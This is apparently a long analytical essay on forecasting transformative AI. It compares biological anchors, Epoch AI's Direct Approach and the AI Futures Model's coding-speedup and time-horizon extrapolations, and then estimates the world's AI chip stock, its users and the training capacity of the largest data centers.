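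The distribution also doesn't predict that anyone will build a single giant model. According to Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra thought that many systems working together, like the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, might be more likely. She used a single model because its cost is easier to estimate, and because somebody may well find a cheaper way before a single model becomes affordable.

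### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, rejects the whole method of estimating AI's compute needs from biology. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems compute.

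He broke the forecasting problem into three parts: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Evolution used methods unlike any engineer's, so the amount of hardware it needed doesn't show how much people will need in 2030 or 2040. Developers also look for methods that need the least computing power, so they are unlikely to follow the compute-heavy route that Cotra estimated.

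He doubted that this route would work at all. He expected the GPT design, if scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

The Open Philanthropy character in the dialogue points out that these criticisms are in tension. If the compute-heavy route works, the compute it needs is a useful upper limit. If it doesn't, there is no reason to call the estimate too high. Yudkowsky admitted there was "some justice to that" and separated his two claims. He thought the estimate was very weak evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, and he had other reasons to expect it before 2050, the report's median date.

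He also pointed to the method's history, since supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^13 operations a second well before 2010 and human-level AI did not follow. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as commenters noted, Moravec had expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed only by 2030. They read his forecast as covering the whole period from 2010 to 2030.

### The replies

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at this rate, 2006 methods should have matched AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times its compute, which he found absurd. Cotra answered that her hypothetical team has several years to develop its methods. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more compute", but she wasn't sure how much more. This answers the objection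 but makes the requirement very hard to test, because the requirement then depends on what an imaginary team would have invented.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the estimate as a rough upper limit. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he argued that once an expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so a new kind of AI would only make it arrive sooner. He added that the report gave people no reason to abandon a shorter forecast they had reached on other grounds.

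This is a good answer to the argument that developers will find a method that needs less compute. It doesn't help if the compute-heavy method fails. Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether it would, and expected something close to the GPT design to be a strong contender. The reply also doesn't match how Cotra used her result. She treated it as a central estimate, which is a much stronger claim than an upper limit, because she expected obstacles such as missing data, safety testing and regulation to cause delays.

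### Whether the anchors mattered

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 and concluded that the choice of anchors had made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if you keep only the one for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The forecast date was too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. Alexander couldn't tell whether the average was sensible by design or by luck.

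Critics replied, correctly, that the cancellation doesn't support the middle estimate. If removing the extremes leaves the average unchanged, that shows only that the extremes were balanced. But Alexander was right that errors in the requirement matter less when growth is fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years.

Alexander was less convincing on horizon length. He ruled out an anchor of seconds because AI models can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with the length of the examples used to train it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that pretraining has a horizon of one token and that post-training arguably has a longer one. If 1% of the examples lasted an hour and the rest a second, the average would be 37 seconds, well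 within Cotra's short range. Models that train mostly on short examples and can then complete tasks lasting hours are evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

The anchor for model size has been less accurate. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a few times Cotra's figure for a mouse brain and about 1/3,000 of what she expected a transformative model to use. A mouse can do many things that Llama can't, but Llama can write working programs, which the size of a mouse's brain gave no reason to expect. This supports Yudkowsky's objection. His prediction that the GPT design would soon stop improving has not held up well, although later developers also changed the design and added reinforcement learning.

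Cotra had described small networks, close to today's models, that learn from examples lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She called this the most likely way for the lifetime anchor to be right, but thought it improbable. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the rate Alexander cites, then GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 70 times the lifetime anchor's median and about a fourteenth of the short-horizon median. The conversion is rough, because some efficiency gains depend on scale. But if transformative AI arrives with roughly this much compute, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which Cotra gave a combined weight of 25%, will be the closest to the truth.

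Cotra's formula remains useful because it shows which quantities determine training compute and how much each one matters. Her estimate still works as a loose upper limit for anyone who believes that larger versions of current models would eventually be transformative. The biology adds little beyond that. If Carlsmith is right, the brain shows that 10^15 FLOP/s can be enough to run a general intelligence, but the compute needed to produce one depends on the training method, and brains provide almost no evidence about that.

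## Estimating the requirement from the performance of existing models

The alternative to estimating from biology is to measure how performance improves as models use more compute, then extrapolate to the performance that would count as transformative. Researchers have to choose a measure, decide what score is high enough, and assume that the relationship holds far beyond the data. In 2023 they measured how well a model imitates human writing. Forecasters now mostly measure how much programming work models can do.

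### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI calls its version of this method the Direct Approach. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the idea that a perfect imitation of an expert is as good as the expert. If a model writes scientific papers that a trained judge can't tell from real ones, it must be about as competent as the scientists it imitates. The compute needed to train it would then be enough to automate the scientists' work.

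They calculate this amount from the model's loss, the average error in its predictions of the next token. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every word. The excess above that minimum is the evidence that an average token of human text gives an ideal judge, who knows all the probabilities, that a person wrote it and not the model. The smaller the excess, the more text the judge needs to tell which wrote it.

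A scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 gives the excess for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. With the constants that Epoch AI used in an interactive version of the method, it is:

excess loss = 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the excess is about 0.12 per token. Being 90% sure who wrote a text takes about 1.76 units of evidence on the same scale, so an ideal judge would need about 15 tokens. People miss most of the clues, so Epoch AI's staff guessed that a trained person would need about 53 times as many tokens, or nearly 800 (about 600 words).

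An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To write a whole paper undetected, a model must have an excess loss one-seventh of Llama's. Reaching that loss takes about 10^31 FLOP if the developer balances model size and data optimally. Excess loss falls so slowly as compute increases that doubling the length of undetected text takes about 90 times as much compute.

Epoch AI's staff weren't sure that one paper was the right length. Their 80% range ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. The median implies a requirement of 5 × 10^34 FLOP with 2023 methods. Uncertainty about length alone spreads the requirement over 13 orders of magnitude, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized the biological anchors for being spread out, but they expected experiments to narrow their own range. In one proposed test,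 volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Imitating an expert is harder than doing the expert's job. A Go program can beat every professional with moves that no person would play, but a judge would immediately recognize from those moves that it wasn't human. Developers may therefore need much less compute to match an expert's competence than to imitate the expert.

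Epoch AI allowed for this by removing two-sevenths of the orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. That fraction, which was a judgment call, reduces 5 × 10^34 FLOP to about 8 × 10^31. Barnett's own central estimate was similar, at around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude.

The bound is also less secure than it looks, because of the allowance for human judges. A judge who misses more clues lets a worse model pass. Raising the allowance from a factor of 53 to 290, still within the range the staff thought plausible, cuts the requirement more than 60,000-fold without making the model any more competent. If judges miss errors of reasoning, a model that can't do science could pass as a scientist.

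The scaling law also describes only pretraining on internet text. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems rather than for sounding like people. This is consistent with the claim that some methods need less compute than imitation, but it makes the loss a poorer guide to what a model can do.

### The Automated Coder and effective compute

By 2025, AI models were doing enough real work to be measured directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argued that benchmark trends had become better evidence of how much compute advanced AI needs than comparisons with the brain. It introduced the AI Futures Model, developed by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

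The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version also had a stricter definition. Under that definition, an Automated Coder brought back to the present and running on 5% of the company's compute would get as much coding done alone as the human programmers would without AI.

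An Automated Coder can carry out experiments but may be poor at choosing them, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The model covers taste in a later stage, which leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher. That system makes human researchers unnecessary too.

The model measures progress toward these milestones in effective compute, which includes the gain from better methods. The requirement is the level of effective compute at which an Automated Coder appears. Nobody has reached that level, so the forecasters take a measure they can observe today, estimate how it rises with effective compute, and extrapolate to the value they expect of an Automated Coder. The original model used only METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding speedup and company revenue. Each author assigns weights to the three measures, and the model uses those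 weights to combine the results.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

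The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is hard to know how far to extrapolate this trend. Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at the current pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required horizon from three years to one year. By August, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon marked the milestone.

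They also disagree with others about the shape of the curve. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. They therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. When Kokotajlo tried steady doubling in December 2025, with everything else unchanged, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model because this one setting can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

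The time horizon measurements also have problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January 2026 set. These problems affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

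METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

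### Coding speedup

The authors' favorite yardstick is how much AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. A speedup of 1× means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. In the simple version of the forecast, this excess doubles at a constant rate:

months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) / (speedup today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a current speedup of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20×. The excess over 1× has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

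| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speedup today is 1.04× | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Speedup today is 4× | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speedup needed is 32× | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The needed speedup, which nobody can observe yet, matters little, since raising it from 20× to 32× adds less than four months. Today's speedup matters most, and the low end of its range matters more than the high end. This is a problem because a speedup as low as 1.04× is plausible. METR found a range of 1.04× to 1.2× in an experiment, though it thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

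The full model represents coding as a collection of tasks of different difficulty, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. It uses today's speedup and its doubling time to set how quickly this happens, then calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks. At that point the speedup is 32× in the median case. AI Futures Project uses 20× in the simple version, which only extends a line, because AI can also finish tasks in less efficient ways than a person would.

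### Whether anyone knows today's speedup

The 4× in the table comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees in spring 2026. A survey seven months earlier gave 1.25×, so the excess over 1× had grown twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was well above the long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, deferring to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys aren't quite comparable, since 1.25× was the median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while 4× was a geometric mean.

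The authors accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this would hardly affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That is true if people overstate the excess over 1× by a constant factor, but not if they overstate it by a constant amount. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI by 40 percentage points on average. Subtracting 40 points from 1.25× gives 0.85×, which would mean that AI slowed people down. The excess would then be negative and have no doubling time.

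People also mean different things by a speedup. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speedup of 3× but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They spend some of the time saved on things like dashboards that nobody would have built by hand.

Records of output don't rely on self-reports, but they can still overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic said its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that each researcher's total output had risen about 2.8-fold, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code was as good as the old. If AI code is nearly twice as long for the same job, the figure falls to about 2. Research also needs compute for experiments, so even a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output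 might speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.8.

Anyone using the formula has to distinguish the speedup on coding from the speedup in overall progress. In the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, the coding speedup is 8×, which would bring the Automated Coder forward to March 2027. Confusing it with the 1.8× speedup in overall progress would give a date in summer 2028.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The August correction for Mythos Preview treated the jump as a departure from a steady trend, and METR's estimate weakens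 the case for that correction. If the trend itself has become steeper, the uncorrected two-month doubling time may be more accurate, and Kokotajlo's other inputs would then give an Automated Coder in spring 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range to base such a large change on.

### Revenue

The remaining yardstick, the leading AI developer's annual revenue, has the advantage that companies count it carefully. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and was rising about 15 points a year in August. The forecasters expected slower growth than this implies, five- to sevenfold a year, and guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder.

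Revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as higher profit margins or a decision to devote more chips to customers. The threshold is also a guess, and two forecasters whose guesses differ by a factor of ten will predict dates 14 to 17 months apart.

All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, mostly by intuition, and acknowledged that they might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. The methods also share one projection of effective compute, so an error in it would affect every date.

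### A single number for compute

The projection assumes that a single number, training compute, determines a model's capability. The researchers who made the projection now call this idea "increasingly fraught". Two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability, depending on how much of it went into reinforcement learning and how long each model works on a problem.

Estimates of effective compute also depend on a measure of capability, because researchers have to compare two equally capable models to say that a new method saves compute. The model's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, on the assumption that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. The forecast therefore mainly extrapolates test scores and speedups, using compute to predict how fast they will rise.

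### Comparison with the biological anchors

The estimates can still be put on roughly the same scale. The table assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the anchors. For the speedup forecast, it also assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute would increase about 120-fold in 21 months from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

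| Estimate | Milestone | FLOP, original methods | FLOP, 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, median | Transformative AI | 3 × 10^34 (2020) | 4 × 10^31 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | Transformative AI | 5 × 10^34 (2023) | 2 × 10^33 |
| Direct Approach, adjusted | Transformative AI | 8 × 10^31 (2023) | 3 × 10^30 |
| Speedup, Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder | 10^29 (2026) | 10^29 |

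Part of the difference comes from the milestone, since automating coding should take less compute than transforming the economy. The rest comes from each method's assumptions. Cotra's estimate depends on future models needing as much computation as a brain and enough long training examples. Barnett and Besiroglu complained that models short of transformative AI test this only indirectly. Their own method assumes that one scaling law holds for another nine orders of magnitude and that a model that can pass as an expert is as capable as one. Researchers could check parts of it now, for example by testing whether readers really need about 600 words to recognize Llama's writing.

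The speedup forecast is, in principle, the easiest to refute. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the speedup should be 3× in January 2027, 5× in June and 9× in November. If it stayed at 2× throughout 2027, the forecast would be wrong. The best test would be an experiment that randomly assigns engineers to work with or without AI, but Kwa reports that METR cannot run one because developers have become too attached to the tools. Forecasters may have to keep relying on surveys and counts of code just as the predicted changes become large.

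A correct forecast for coding would also not settle how much compute transformative AI needs. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is true of much of programming but not of choosing a research direction. A company could reach a 20× speedup in coding with models that still couldn't design a useful evaluation, and nobody has a comparable trend for estimating how much more compute that ability would take.

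## Counting the world's AI chips and who uses them

Developers can train transformative AI only on chips that have been made and installed. No chip designer publishes a full count of its sales. Analysts estimate the total from company accounts or by looking for the data centers that hold the chips, and Epoch AI uses both methods.

### Adding up different chips

Some AI chips are several times faster than others, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOPS. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's older A100 as 0.32.

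Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because the major developers now use it widely for both training and inference. The choice rarely affects the result, since most chips double their speed when the precision halves.

### From company accounts to chips

For Nvidia and AMD, the calculation starts from revenue:

chips sold ≈ revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

AMD reports revenue for its whole data center division, which also sells ordinary processors, but it has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year, the MI300X, sold for $10,000 to $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from the MI300X, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 of them. Because AMD sold several AI chips at different prices, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates each chip's share of revenue from launch dates and company statements, then repeats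 the calculation many times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue. That puts revenue from custom accelerators at $8 billion to $8.5 billion, most of it from Google. The analysts estimate the price per chip by adding up the cost of the parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' chip counts.

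Amazon discloses little about its Trainium chips in its accounts, so the analysts started with two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, which seemed to hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown 150% in the quarter after the campuses began to open, which suggested that the campuses held at least half of the total. The analysts settled on an estimate of 2 to 3 million chips by the end of 2025.

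Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million chips for Amazon was too high. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI had warned that its Amazon estimate was its least reliable. The error has little effect on the world total, because the extra 1.1 million chips amount to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of all the AI chips sold.

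### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20.2 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips account for over 13 million of these H100 equivalents, Google's TPUs for about 3.7 million, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million. Most of the increase since then seems to come from one more quarter of sales, because the total at the end of September 2025 was about 16 million. Sales have risen further in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100e. That is more than half of Google's TPU stock at the start of the year.

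The Nvidia part of the total is the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments. Most of the estimates for individual chip models could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Neither omission should change the total much, since the five largest designers dominate the market and most of the stock is less than two years old.

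A bigger problem is that a chip takes time to install after its designer records the sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Either figure is a better denominator than 20 million for calculating a developer's share of world compute.

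### Counting data centers

In the second method, Epoch AI's analysts find sites by searching company announcements, news reports, permits and social media, then study satellite images of each one. They estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity that its computing equipment can draw. If the company has disclosed the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the power each chip needs. Otherwise they estimate the power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove. About 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

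Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), provides a check on the cooling method. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 121 chillers in a satellite image from September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing describes a first cluster there of about 110,000 GB200 chips using about 210 megawatts. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the cluster had about 278,000 H100e.

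Converting power to compute requires knowing which chips a site uses, and satellite images don't show them. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of power, compared with 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. But New Carlisle runs on Trainium2 chips and has about 818,000 H100e, while Abilene has newer Nvidia chips and about 1,019,000. A wrong guess about the chips can make the compute estimate badly wrong even if the power estimate is right. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, mostly because it revised the assumed mix of chips, while the power estimate fell by only 1%.

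The method also misses most of the world's chips. When Epoch AI launched its data center database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By March 2026 the database covered 5.2 million H100e, or 26% of the total. It now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 megawatts when complete, and small sites are hard to find.

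A count of data centers shows where the largest concentrations of chips are and when they started running, which company accounts don't include. But it can't replace sales figures as an estimate of the world total.

### Owners and users

Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI infers from this, along with analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, that in 2025 Microsoft bought about 21% of Nvidia's data center products by value, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Google also has its TPUs and probably owns more AI compute than any other company, about a quarter of the world total.

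Owners often don't use the chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google and Meta use many of theirs for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents out others. Competitors also rent to each other. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to let Anthropic use all of its older site, Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. A list of owners would attribute those chips to SpaceXAI rather than Anthropic.

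In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A power figure in an OpenAI memo |
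| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its data centers |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running chips if installation takes three months, or about half if it takes six. The rest of the world's AI compute went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, scientific models and other uses.

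### How OpenAI's power figures anchor the estimates

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier.

With its share of the server and networking equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the GB200's. That mix gives 945 H100e per megawatt:

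1,900 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model gives a slightly lower figure, 1.74 million, probably because it includes some older A100s. The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips, since the same power would support 1.3 million H100e if they were all H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. OpenAI didn't specify whether its figures include cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that they do, in which case the number of chips is lower.

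OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at that year's rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e by December. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring because they start from different facts. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

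The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If it also had 42% as much computing power, it would have 0.73 million H100e, which is below the interval in the table. But Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. The two Amazon campuses alone had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e for Anthropic, and it rented many other chips, so a total of about a million seems more likely than 0.73 million.

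For Google DeepMind, the analysts start from about 5 million H100e that Google owns and assume that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its compute goes to its cloud business. The analysts guess that DeepMind uses 35% of that half, mainly to run its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. This gives 1.58 million H100e, but no disclosure supports the 35% or the 57%. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess that its AI lab gets about half of the company's chips. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two sites that analysts could examine.

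These estimates can't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, and the ranking may have changed since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left about 900,000 H100e for research, including training, at the end of the year. In 2024, it had used a larger share for research. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

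### What the largest site could train

Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data center, with about 1,475,000 H100e according to Epoch AI. Suppose one developer used all of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization. With the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOPS, the hardware method gives:

(1.475 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is more than five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which the site could match in under 19 days. Training in an 8-bit format at the same utilization would double the total to 10^28.

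No developer is likely to do this. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software. The site also grew from 278,000 H100e in October 2025 to 1.1 million in June 2026 and reached its present size only in November, so nobody has had its full capacity for 100 days.

Even for a developer with the whole site to itself, the run would use about $5 billion worth of computing at the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour that long contracts cost in August 2025. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in all of 2025. The developer would also have to stop using the site's chips to serve customers and to run the experiments that show how to train the model. If OpenAI gave final training runs a tenth of its 900,000 research H100e, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, it could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, which is close to the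 estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Such a run would also be hard to keep going. Meta's cluster of 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Colossus 2 has nearly 600,000 chips, and if they failed as often as Meta's, failures would interrupt training about every five minutes. Developers would need much better ways to continue after a failure, or would have to divide the site into smaller clusters.

A training run could use more computing power than the largest site has, because developers can connect several sites for one run. This is still uncommon, and developers have shown it to work only on a smaller scale.

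### Why H100-equivalents mislead for inference

An H100e measures arithmetic speed, but inference often depends more on memory speed. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 terabytes a second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. To produce each token for one user, they must read all of a model's parameters, so with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each they can produce at most about 190 tokens a second. This uses only 0.3% of their peak arithmetic speed, so chips with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster.

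Developers use chips more efficiently by serving many users at once, because the chips can then read the parameters once to produce a token for each user. But the server also has to store a cache of intermediate results from each conversation, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 33 gigabytes. After storing the parameters, eight H100s have room for about 15 such conversations.

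Agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make this worse. Each step adds a little text to a long history, so almost everything the model needs is already in the cache. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, points out that agents' speed therefore depends heavily on storing the cache and moving it between chips.

The H100e measures a chip's arithmetic speed and doesn't account for its memory. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, even though its memory is larger and about 1.4 times as fast. A Trainium2 counts as only two-thirds of an H100e, although it has about as much memory as an H100.

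In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and communication into account. The index showed 4.6-fold growth over the past year, but forecasters who used H100 equivalents (H100e) to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run would have put the growth at 2.6-fold.

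## Projecting how much compute can be built and paid for

The supply of AI compute grows when buyers spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more performance. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing the first figure by the second gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate in the filings of the five largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers), which have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year.

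Progress has been uneven around these averages. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers who rent chips don't always benefit. The hourly rental price of a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight.

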